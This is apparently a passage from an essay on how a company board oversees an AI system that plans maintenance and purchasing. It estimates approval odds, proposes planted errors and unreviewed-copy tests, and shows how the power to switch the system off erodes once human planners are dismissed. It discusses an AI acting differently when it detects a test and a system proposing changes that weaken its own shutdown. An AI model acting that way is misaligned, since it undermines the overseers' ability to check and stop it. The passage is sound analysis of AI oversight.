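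A director who spends 17 hours a month on the job has 34 hours between meetings, or about an hour and forty minutes for each of the 20 proposals. That is enough time for the two engineers to judge a maintenance plan. But the board has never drawn up its own list of matters the system must bring to it, so the system picks the 20 proposals from thousands of decisions, and the directors spend no time on the rest.

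The unbroken run of approvals looks bad. Suppose one proposal in twenty has a fault that a careful board should notice, and these directors notice half of such faults. They should then change about three proposals a year. The chance that they would change none of the 120 is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Either the faults are rarer than that or the directors notice fewer of them. Planted errors would help to show which.

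The system might also have learned what the board dislikes. Directors would find it almost impossible to check this with a human chief executive, but their own adviser can give a copy of the system last year's cases and tell it that no board will review its proposals. If the copy postpones 30 inspections that the original system carried out on time, the board has been influencing maintenance without rejecting anything. If the copy makes the same proposals, the board has probably had no effect. The test would be less reliable if the copy could tell it was being tested.

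The directors have only a modest personal stake in how well the company is run. Each receives a fixed $100,000 a year, and the company exempts them from damages for carelessness. A fatal accident would ruin their reputations, but a postponed inspection may do no harm until long after they have left. The company could hold back part of their pay for five years and cancel it if serious accidents increased. That would be fair for maintenance, because they have breakdown figures and two engineers. Penalising them for overpriced motors would make less sense until they can check the price.

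On these facts, the board has some real control over maintenance but mostly lends its name to purchasing. It could cheaply gain more control over purchasing by having an outside buyer price a random sample of parts each quarter.

The power to stop the system would cost more to maintain. Suppose the company has dismissed everyone who used to plan the engineers' routes. Switching the system off for a week would then cost $2 million in missed repairs and penalties. The directors estimate from the call centre's figures that a new maintenance schedule has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost the company $5 million, an expected loss of $500,000. Directors who considered only the company's money would leave the system running, although they have the legal right to stop it.

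If the company had kept six planners, at $600,000 a year, a week without the system might cost only $200,000, and the directors would switch it off. But in most years the system could do all of the planners' work for less money, and a system instructed to raise profits would eventually propose dismissing them. If the directors approved that proposal along with the other 19, they would still have the right to stop the system, but doing so would usually cost the company too much.
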